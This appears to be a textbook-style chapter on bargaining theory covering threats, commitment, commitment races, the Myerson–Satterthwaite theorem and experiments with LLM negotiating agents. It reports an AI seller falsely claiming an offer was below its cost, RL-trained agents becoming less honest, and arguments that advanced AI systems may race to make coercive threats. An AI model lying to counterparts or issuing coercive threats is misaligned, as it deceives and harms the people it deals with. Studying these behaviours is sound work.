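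Suppose A and B can gain 10 in total by cooperating and can divide it in any way. If they part without a deal, each gets 2, so Nash's rule gives each of them 5. But A can also harm B in a way that would leave both worse off, with 1 for A and −3 for B. If A threatens to do this, cooperation is worth 12 more in total than disagreement. Each party gains 6 over the new disagreement point, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. The threat raises A's share by 2, although A never carries it out.

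If A and B are dividing 10 and their disagreement payoffs are a and b, A's share is (10 + a − b)/2. A threat therefore increases a party's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the party making it.

If B can harm A in the same way, B has the same incentive. Suppose each would get −4 if both carried out their threats. When both threaten, the division goes back to 5 each. Neither can safely drop its threat alone, because it would then get only 3. They are no better off than without threats, but if bargaining broke down, they would now lose 18 in total instead of 6.

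All of this depends on the rule that forces the parties to carry out their threats. Without it, if B refused to pay, A would get a payoff of 1 from harming B and 2 from walking away, so A would walk away. B could foresee this, so the threat would have no effect.

### Ellsberg on blackmail

Daniel Ellsberg took up this problem in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat hard to believe.

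A threat can work even if its target isn't certain that it will be carried out. In the example above, B gets 3 by complying. If B resists, it gets 5 when A backs down and settles for an even split, and −3 when A punishes. Complying is the better choice whenever B thinks the probability of punishment is above one quarter.

Ellsberg described four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably. It can put up a forfeit, which in this example would have to exceed 4, the amount A saves by settling instead of punishing. It can leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do. It can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art that logic could not fully explain, because the victim's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

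Anger may make some threats credible without any deliberate technique. In a game from *Credible Threats* (2025), the first player can share, which gives the first player 7 and the second 13, or grab. If the first player grabs, the second can accept, for payoffs of 17 and 3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about these payoffs would accept the 3. But one who has threatened to punish, and believes the threat will work, expects 13. Getting only 3 is then more frustrating, which may be enough to make the second player punish, even though that means giving up the 3.

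### Binding oneself

In the game of Chicken over the price, the seller's agent wants $90 and the buyer's agent wants $70. If the buyer's agent could show that it had bound itself to insist on $70, the seller's agent would have to choose between a gain of $10 and no sale. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the paradox that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up its freedom to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it.

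In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he has a reason to refuse it, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that the third party will otherwise get nothing. Schelling suggested that betting with many people would make this harder.

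Union officials sometimes do something similar when they persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than $2 an hour. If they later wanted to accept $1.60, they might lose their jobs or be unable to prevent a strike. Muthoo adds that such commitments are usually partial, since officials can still back down at some loss to themselves. The party that would lose more by backing down tends to get the better terms.

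A promise also requires commitment, but the commitment is made to the other party. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is valuable because it lets a company make promises that others will believe. A kidnapper who wants to release a victim may be unable to do so safely, because the victim cannot commit to staying silent. Some threats also need a promise, because B has no reason to pay A to avoid harm if A would harm B anyway.

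### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat of certain disaster is hard to believe when the disaster would ruin both sides. Schelling's alternative was a threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes his image of two climbers roped together beside a crevasse, arguing over what to do next. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip.

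Suppose the buyer's agent insists on $70. The seller's agent would gain $10 by accepting, so a threat to end the deal outright would not be credible. The seller's agent could instead hold out for one more round, with a 10% chance that the deal collapses. Even if it planned to accept $70 afterwards, holding out would reduce the seller's expected gain by only $1, while reducing the buyer's by $3.

Each agent gains $10 by yielding and $30 if the other yields. Each would therefore accept up to a two-thirds chance of losing the sale if the other side would yield whenever the talks survived. If a rival had offered the seller $65, the seller would gain $5 after a collapse and would accept a risk of up to 80%. That offer helps the seller here because the talks might end without the seller choosing to leave, though it is too low to matter under the outside option principle.

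Schelling also suggested dividing a threat into small steps. A government that threatens to end all foreign aid over a minor misuse of funds may not be believed. It can more easily convince the recipient that each misuse will bring a small cut, and it can prove this by making the first few cuts.

### Commitments that collide

Commitment helps only if the other side has not already made an incompatible commitment. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller bargaining by letter in a society where everyone treats a signed offer as final. If they signed incompatible offers before either letter arrived, there would be no sale, even though both wanted one.

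Vincent Crawford's 1982 model shows that such impasses can be hard to avoid. The parties make demands before they know how costly backing down will be, and each learns only its own cost. Surprisingly, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement when high costs of backing down are unlikely, as Dutta summarises in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011).

A simplified version of the sale shows how this can happen. Each agent decides whether to try to commit to its preferred price. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and an agent whose attempt fails can back down without penalty. If just one agent succeeds, it gets its preferred price. If both succeed, there is no sale, and if neither does, the price is $80.

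| | Other agent does not try | Other agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected gain from not trying** | 20 | 20 − 10q |
| **Expected gain from trying** | 20 + 10q | 20(1 − q²) |

When q is below one half, each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. At q = 0.3, both try, 9% of sales fail, and each agent gains $18.20 on average instead of the $20 each would gain if neither tried. At q = 0.8, an agent that expects the other to try gains $12 on average by holding back and only $7.20 by trying too. There is then an equilibrium in which one agent tries to commit, the other holds back and no sales fail. Both agents have more reason to try the weaker form of commitment because it is less likely that both will succeed and the sale will fail.

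The loss becomes small when commitments hardly ever succeed. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes approach a version of Nash's solution as both parties' power to commit goes to zero.

Parties at an impasse both want to end it, but each prefers to do so on terms that favour it. Schelling thought a negotiator could sometimes help by giving the other side an excuse to concede, for instance by showing that a concession was consistent with that side's original principle. Some parties may reach agreement more easily than others. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers familiar with each other agree immediately, even though making concessions carries a penalty.

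### A small chance of obstinacy

Even if neither party has made a commitment, each may worry that the other has. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added obstinate bargainers to a model like Rubinstein's. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and refuses less. A rational bargainer can imitate this behaviour, hoping the other side will give in.

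Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) give formulas that apply to the sale. Suppose each side demands $30 of the $40 surplus, each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and delay reduces the value of a gain by 10% a day. A rational agent that concedes gains $10. Waiting another day costs it about $1, but it gains an extra $20 if the other side concedes that day, so it is willing to wait only if the chance of that is at least 5%. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate of 5% a day, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

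About half of these negotiations are still unsettled after a week. After 60 days, any agent still holding out must be obstinate, and about one negotiation in 400 never ends in a deal. A rational agent expects only $10, so two rational agents who meet lose half the surplus on average. An agent that proposed $80 to end the delay would reveal that it was not obstinate. The other side would then hold out, and the first agent would do best to concede.

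Greedier demands can also backfire. If the seller's side demands $25 instead of $30, the buyer's side can get $15 by conceding, so each day of delay costs the buyer's side about $1.50, compared with $1 for the seller's side. This weakens the buyer's side, which, according to the formulas, now concedes immediately with a probability of 63%. The seller's expected gain rises from $10 to about $19.50. If the chance of obstinacy on each side were 0.1% instead of 5%, the buyer's side would concede immediately 90% of the time.

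Abreu and Gul show that when obstinate bargainers are very rare and there are many possible demands to imitate, delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share. If one side discounts the future at half the other's rate, it gets two thirds of the surplus. Levin describes an extension by Abreu and David Pearce in which the parties can harm each other during the talks. As the chance that a party is committed becomes very small, the division approaches the one in Nash's variable-threat game. This partly answers the objection that Nash assumed binding threats, since a small chance of commitment can have the same effect on the terms.

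Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the Abreu–Gul model in laboratory experiments, reported in *Bargaining and reputation*, and found that people did imitate obstinate bargainers. AI agents may also face rigid opponents, such as the Tough strategy in the item-division tests.

### Commitment races

If the first party to commit has an advantage, each party has a reason to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems to commit before they understand the consequences. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they will give in to a credible threat unless they care enough about how giving in would affect their reputation.

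An agent can gain by committing before others do if the others will adapt to its commitment once they learn of it. An agent that can predict another's commitment may adapt to the prediction even though the two have never communicated, so committing first does not have to mean committing earlier in time. Waiting to learn more would help all the agents avoid mistakes, but an agent that waits could lose the advantage of committing first.

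This can go wrong even if the agents are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies, one using Nash's rule to decide what counts as bullying and the other using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the $100 example from the discussion of those rules, A might insist on the $66.67 that Nash's rule gives it, and B on the $38.20 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it. Their claims would exceed the money available by $4.87. Each would believe its claim was fair, and they could end up fighting over the difference.

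One objection is that binding commitments are hard to make. Schelling noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make them, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein shared his scepticism. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might alter its own code. This would make commitment easier, but the other side would still need evidence that the code was genuine and that nobody could change it back. A company that could rewrite its agent's instructions after a refusal would have the same credibility problem as a human negotiator.

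Another objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee the danger and think before committing. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh the danger, but argues that the race would still push them to commit earlier than they otherwise should. He also points out that humans do make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, although reputation usually discourages this, and that reputation could restrain AI systems less. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

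*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

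### Refusing to reward threats

A threat is worth making only if the victim is likely to give in. If B always refuses, A's threat to harm B can bring A only 1, compared with 5 from ordinary bargaining. If A knows this, it has no reason to make the threat. This is the strongest argument against the idea that the first to commit always wins, but always refusing has drawbacks.

Some parties will make threats anyway, because they don't know the policy, are stubborn, or want to impress others. Suppose that if B were willing to comply, it would face a threat in every negotiation and get 3 each time. If B always refuses, it gets 5 when the policy deters a threat and −3 when it doesn't. Refusing is better on average only if it deters more than three quarters of the threats.

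The policy also has to be visible early. Schelling warned that a party should seem obstinate before the other side commits to a threat, because refusing afterwards only ensures that the threatener carries it out. He gave several examples of rules that protect people by making them unable to comply. A police officer who writes a driver's number on a non-erasable ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer be pressured into letting the offence go. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they cannot prove how they voted.

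It may also be unclear what counts as a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides prefer a payment to the threatened outcome. According to the post *extortion and trade negotiations*, the victim of a true threat is worse off giving in than they would have been by default, and the threatener would lose by carrying the threat out. A's threat to harm B fits this description if ordinary bargaining is the default. A seller's warning that it will accept a rival buyer's better offer does not, because the seller would gain by doing so. But parties may disagree about the default, and a party that treats every hard bargain as extortion will lose good deals.

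A less rigid policy is to give in some of the time, but not often enough to make the threat profitable. Mikhail Samin recommends this in the LessWrong post *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*. If A is bound to carry out its threat, it gets 7 when B complies and 1 when B refuses. As long as B complies less than two thirds of the time, A's expected payoff is below the 5 it could get without threatening. If A makes the threat anyway, B's expected payoff from complying just under two thirds of the time is about 1, compared with 3 from always complying and −3 from always refusing.

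The same policy would limit the damage from the clash between the two bargaining rules. If A asks for $66.67 and B thinks $61.80 is A's fair share, B can accept with a probability just below 61.80/66.67, or about 93%. A then gains nothing on average by asking for more than B thinks is fair, and the deal fails about 7% of the time instead of always. However, A has to know the odds in advance, and A can't tell from a single refusal whether B was following this policy or being obstinate. Safe Pareto improvements, which change the instructions that principals give their agents, are another way to reduce this kind of damage.

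## Private information and missed deals

In most of the examples so far, both sides knew that the seller would accept $60 and that the buyer would pay $100. In a real sale, each agent usually knows only its own principal's reservation price, and can often get a better deal by hiding that price.

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60, and its agent can make one final offer. The agent thinks the buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If it asks for $61, it has a 39% chance of gaining $1. If it asks for $80, it has a 20% chance of gaining $20, or $4 on average, and no other price does better. But a buyer who would pay up to $75 will refuse, so the deal fails even though any price between $60 and $75 would have benefited both sides and neither made a mistake. Economists use this kind of failure to explain strikes and lawsuits, and political scientists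 use it to explain some wars.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A better procedure might seem likely to solve the problem, such as several rounds of offers, sealed bids or a neutral referee. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can solve it completely. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller with a single object, and makes these assumptions:

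- Private values: each party knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. It does know how likely each possible value is.
- Independence: learning one party's valuation would reveal nothing about the other's.
- Overlapping ranges: each valuation can fall anywhere within an interval, and the two intervals overlap. A gain from trade is therefore possible but not certain.
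- Risk neutrality: each party cares only about its average gain, measured in money.

A mechanism is any set of rules that determines whether the object changes hands and how much the buyer pays. The theorem says that no mechanism can meet all four of the following requirements:

- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting its true valuation if the other does the same.
- Individual rationality: a party that knows its own valuation never expects to lose by taking part.
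- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.
- Ex post efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.

The revelation principle extends theorems about truthful reports to negotiators who bluff. Suppose two agents haggle, and their bluffing strategies form an equilibrium. Each could instead give its true reservation price to a machine that plays the agent's strategy for it. Neither agent would gain by lying to the machine, because a lie could only change a strategy that was already the agent's best. Every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure can therefore be matched by a truthful mechanism with the same results, so if no truthful mechanism is efficient, no bargaining procedure is either.

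Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that the theorem also covers negotiations that take time, if both parties discount the future at the same rate, so adding more rounds of offers does not remove the loss. In these negotiations, some of the loss may come from late agreements instead of failed ones.

### A proof for evenly spread valuations

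The proof is short when both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100. Let c be the object's value to the seller, which is also the seller's cost of giving it up, and let v be its value to the buyer.

If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v gets the object whenever c is below v, which happens with probability v. Let U(v) be this buyer's expected gain. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + h, could report v. It would face the same chance of trade and the same expected payment, but it would value the object h more, so it would expect U(v) + hv. Honesty has to be at least as good, so U(v + h) is at least U(v) + hv. Likewise, a buyer with value v must not gain by reporting v + h, so U(v + h) is at most U(v) + h(v + h). As h shrinks, these limits meet, and U must rise at the rate v. Therefore

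U(v) = U(0) + v²/2.

Individual rationality means that U(0) cannot be negative, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Honest and efficient trade therefore requires the two parties to gain at least 1/3 between them on average.

But trade creates only 1/6 on average. For a buyer with value v, the surplus is v − c when the seller's cost c is below v and zero otherwise, which averages v²/2. Averaging v²/2 over all buyer values gives 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, as much as the entire expected surplus. In dollars, an average meeting creates $16.67 of surplus, and making both sides honest would cost another $16.67.

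Ausubel and colleagues describe a mechanism that would work with such a subsidy. If the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. For example, if the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer's value is $100, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $100, and the outsider adds $40. Neither party gains by lying, because its report affects whether there is a sale but not the price it pays or receives. The subsidy is large because the buyer and seller each gain the full $40 surplus, while the sale creates only $40 in total.

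Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the assumptions. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below $50 and the buyer's value is above $50, a fixed price of $50 is efficient. A fixed price can also work if there are gaps between the possible valuations. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely. At a price of 2, they trade only when the seller's valuation is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case where both can gain. Efficient trade may also be possible if the valuations are correlated, or if the parties know each other's valuations and are uncertain only about each other's patience.

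### The double auction

Since some loss is unavoidable, we can ask how small it can be. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure called a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, there is no sale.

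When both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the procedure has an equilibrium in which

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4, and buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12.

A seller whose cost is $60 asks for $65, and a buyer who values the item at $100 bids $75, so they trade at $70. A buyer who values it at only $80 bids $61.67 and the sale fails, although it would have made the two of them $20 better off in total.

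The seller can't do better than asking $65. Bids are evenly spread between $8.33 and $75. Raising the ask by a dollar would add 50 cents to the price when the bid is between about $65 and $75, but it would lose the sale when the bid is between $65 and $66. Each lost sale would have been worth about $5 to the seller. The 50-cent gain is ten times as likely as the $5 loss, so the two effects cancel.

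The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4, or $25. The expected gain from trade is then 9/64 instead of 1/6, so the double auction captures 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gains. It misses the 7/16 of profitable sales that have the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other mechanism does better in this case without a subsidy.

| Procedure | When there is a sale | Share of possible gains |
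|---|---|---|
| Double auction | The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25 | 84% |
| Seller makes one final offer | The buyer's value is at least halfway from the seller's cost to $100 | 75% |
| Fixed price of $50 | The seller's cost is below $50 and the buyer's value is above it | 75% |

The figure of 84% depends on the parties keeping to the rules. With probability 7/32, the parties learn from the two sealed prices that a sale would create a gain of less than $25. They then have to walk away from a deal that both know is profitable, as Ausubel and colleagues point out. They would prefer to keep talking, but if they expected to do so, they would have less reason to make serious offers in the first place. The auction also has worse equilibria. In one, the seller always asks for $100 and the buyer always bids $0, and neither can gain by changing its offer alone.

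Other distributions of valuations can lead to larger losses, but *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports a recent proof by Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang that the best mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains. Competition also reduces losses. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the proportion of gains lost shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders, so ten times as many traders reduce it to about a hundredth.

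All the gains from trade can be lost when one party's information also affects the other's valuation, as in George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Suppose a car is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, who knows its quality, and 50% more to any buyer. At a price of $60, only owners who value their cars below $60 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to a buyer, so the buyer would lose $15 on average. Buyers would also lose on average at any other price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no mechanism can produce any trade here, although both sides could gain from the sale of any car.

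### Cheap talk

The parties could try telling each other their reservation prices. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, it commits nobody to anything, and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much such a message can convey when sender and receiver want different things.

Suppose a contractor knows how much work a house needs, from $0 to $100, and the client will spend whatever seems necessary. The contractor always wants the client to spend $10 more than the house needs. The contractor cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if the client believed it, the contractor would add $10.

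A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the contractor says "small job" if the need is below $30 and "big job" if it is above. The client responds by spending $15 or $65, the average need in each case. When the need is exactly $30, the contractor would like the client to spend $40, which is equally far from $15 and $65. The contractor therefore prefers $15 when the need is below $30 and $65 when it is above, and has no reason to lie. If the contractor wanted the client to overspend by $25 or more, no message would convey anything. Yang and Nyarko (2026) note in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that a negotiator may be able to convey the broad outlines of what she knows but not the details.

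The conflict is sharper over price. Every seller wants buyers to believe its cost is high, whether or not it is. If buyers raised their offers on hearing "my cost is $75", a seller with a cost of $60 would say it too, so buyers would learn little from the claim. Talk can still matter in other ways. In the double auction, for instance, a seller whose cost is above $75 knows it will never make a sale, so it has a reason to propose different rules before anyone bids.

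*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a negotiation in which a false claim preceded a missed deal. The seller, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of $22.40, and the buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had a value of $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had correctly calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer then privately estimated that the seller's cost was somewhat above $25 and made a last offer of $26. The seller rejected it, again citing its cost, and they lost a surplus of $4.20. One transcript cannot show that the lie caused the failure, but the lie did mislead the buyer without benefiting the seller.

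### How AI agents handle hidden reservation prices

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a setting close to the theorem's. Neither agent knew the other's reservation price or whether a profitable deal existed. Five leading models played both buyer and seller against each other in 15,000 negotiations.

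The model that got the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened with demands far from its own limit and conceded gradually. Falling demands let a seller charge eager buyers more and still reach the others later. Cautious buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Even the strongest agents missed some possible gains, as we would expect from the theorem, though ordinary mistakes may also have contributed.

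Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models and found it hard to teach them when to walk away. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The reward did not distinguish between refusing a bad deal and accepting one.

Equilibrium play gives a more exact standard. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a retailer buying stock from a supplier. The retailer knew whether demand would be high or low, and the supplier thought each equally likely. They bargained over the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can at every stage given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs sensibly from what the other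 side does. In this equilibrium, when the supplier makes the first offer, a retailer with high demand accepts it, while one with low demand refuses and makes a counter-offer, and the delay reveals that demand is low.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main comparison, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because a profitable contract existed whether demand was high or low, and both sides could work that out. However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. At the discount factors in the prompts, this delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. This loss measures how the agents handled the game they were given, since a round of messages between AI agents takes only seconds.

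Agents can also make deals that should have failed. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's comparison agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Someone using a cheap model could prevent most of this damage with a program that checks each contract for a loss before the agent accepts it.

### Dishonesty that did not pay

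Hiding a reservation price and lying about it are different tactics. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examined both in a version of the double auction with up to six rounds, where agents could send messages with their offers. Five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's reservation price. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness).

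When only one side knew both prices, its average honesty was close to 1, meaning its claims were misleading but technically true. It still got the worse deal with all five models, although theory for similar procedures predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, informed sellers got 29% of the surplus and uninformed buyers got 70%. When the buyer was informed instead, the seller got 68%.

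The offers help explain this. Uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. Informed agents made more moderate opening demands and conceded more. An agent that doesn't know its demand is impossible has no reason to hold back, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues liken this ignorance to a commitment, as in Schelling's argument that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining.

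These experiments do not test the theorem, because a profitable deal always existed. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have worked every time. The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of cases. Each of the five models played only against itself, so an informed agent might do better against a different opponent.

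Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus, not for deception. Training the buyer lowered prices by 45% of the surplus in the condition it had trained for, and training the seller raised them by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The trained agents also became less honest, by about 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. In one case, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average.

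Honesty scores fell with training, but this does not prove that lying earned the extra money. When the researchers removed the messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it seems to have depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept its advantage on the sales it made, which suggests that it relied more on aggressive offers, but in one condition it closed only 2.5% of deals without messages, compared with 63% with them. When both sides were trained together, they closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available surplus compared with untrained agents. The exact honesty scores depend on which model does the rating, but scores from a second model also fell.

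### When disclosure makes things worse

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether revealing hidden information prevents missed deals, using ten models in three markets. In the first, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. In the second, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. In the third, three buyers and three sellers took part in a one-round double auction.

In each market, the researchers compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also received coarse information: how the other side ranked the goods, whether a profitable deal existed, or how the traders ranked by value and cost. Under full disclosure, they knew everyone's exact values.

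| Market and model | Gains with coarse information | Gains with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Exchange of goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Full disclosure reduced the gains of nine of the ten models in the double auction. The agents' prices still ranked the traders well enough to match the right buyers with the right sellers, and those matches could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers set their asks further above their costs and most buyers set their bids further below their values, so many bids no longer reached the asks. The losses were greatest where the profits were large, because the traders had more to bargain over.

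When agents traded goods, disclosing exact values helped some models find better trades and helped others take more from their partners. In the markets where GPT-6 Sol's second agent had the greater opportunity to take from its partner, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and full disclosure helped nine of the ten models.

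In bargaining over a single item with four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% but made the deals far less equal. On a scale where an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which shows that hidden valuations make full efficiency impossible, but not that revealing them is enough to achieve it. When everyone knows the values, a one-round double auction resembles the game in which two agents each claimed part of $40. A buyer who bids $65 for an item worth $100 claims $35 of the surplus, and a seller with a cost of $60 who asks for $95 also claims $35. The sale fails because the agents have not coordinated on a division. When the values were hidden, the agents demanded less because neither knew how much it could safely claim.

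The comparison also differs from the theorem's. The 94.6% comes from agents who knew how the traders ranked, rather than only their own values. In single-item bargaining, the coarse information confirmed that a profitable deal existed, which removes the uncertainty the theorem depends on. And the theorem describes players in equilibrium, while these models ran at low reasoning effort and sometimes made errors.

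### Can a mediator help?

A mediator could learn both sides' secrets without passing them on. Yang and Nyarko tested a version of this idea with people negotiating the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, a deal was final once the pair had made it. In the other half, after the pair made a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

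Both sides accepted the mediator's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those without it. They also thought the agreement was fairer. The mediator did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added terms that few pairs had included themselves, such as the closing date, payment and technical help with the transfer.

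People have more reason to share private information once the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs a domain name for a product launch should hide her urgency while the price is undecided, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, she can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, but 94% of winners did so afterwards.

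Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had no interview. The participants were also playing assigned roles for small bonuses. More importantly for missed deals, the mediator entered only after a pair had agreed, so it improved existing bargains but did not help pairs who failed to reach one.

The theorem also limits a mediator who enters earlier. Myerson and Satterthwaite's model already includes a mediator, since each party reports its valuation in confidence to a coordinator who decides whether there is a sale and at what price. The theorem applies because the parties can lie to the coordinator. If a mediator asks for each side's reservation price and proposes the midpoint, the process is equivalent to the double auction, so a seller with a cost of $60 reports $65 and a buyer with a value of $100 reports $75. Confidentiality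 does not help, because each side lies to influence the price the mediator proposes. When valuations are evenly spread, even the best mediator without a subsidy captures only 84% of the possible gains.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator in the exchange of goods. It came close to the maximum when it had everyone's exact values, but the researchers supplied those values, so the agents had no chance to misreport them. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation. A mediator that could verify valuations, for instance from a company's accounts, might also prevent misreporting.

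A profit-seeking mediator can cause further losses. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable policy for a broker who controls all trade between the two parties. If both parties' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the broker allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $50. On average, this eliminates half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker takes half of what remains.

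The parties can get around the theorem by joining a mechanism before they know their own valuations. A mediator could charge each party $8.33 in advance and then run the subsidised mechanism described above, in which each side receives the whole surplus from a sale. Each party would gain $16.67 on average before the fee, and the two fees would cover the average subsidy. Both would report their valuations honestly, and every profitable sale would go through. But a seller who already knew that its cost was $60 would expect to gain only $8 from the mechanism, so it would refuse to pay $8.33 to join.

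## Why bargaining gives way to costly conflict

War is harder to explain than a failed sale because it destroys things the parties already own, in addition to forgoing the gains from a deal. Fearon (1995) set out the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know before a war that fighting will use up lives and money, so whatever division of territory the war produces, both would have done better to agree to it at the start.

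Fearon asked whether rational leaders who took the losses from war into account could still end up fighting. He set aside wars that happen because some leaders are irrational, or because some enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3, which means any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7.

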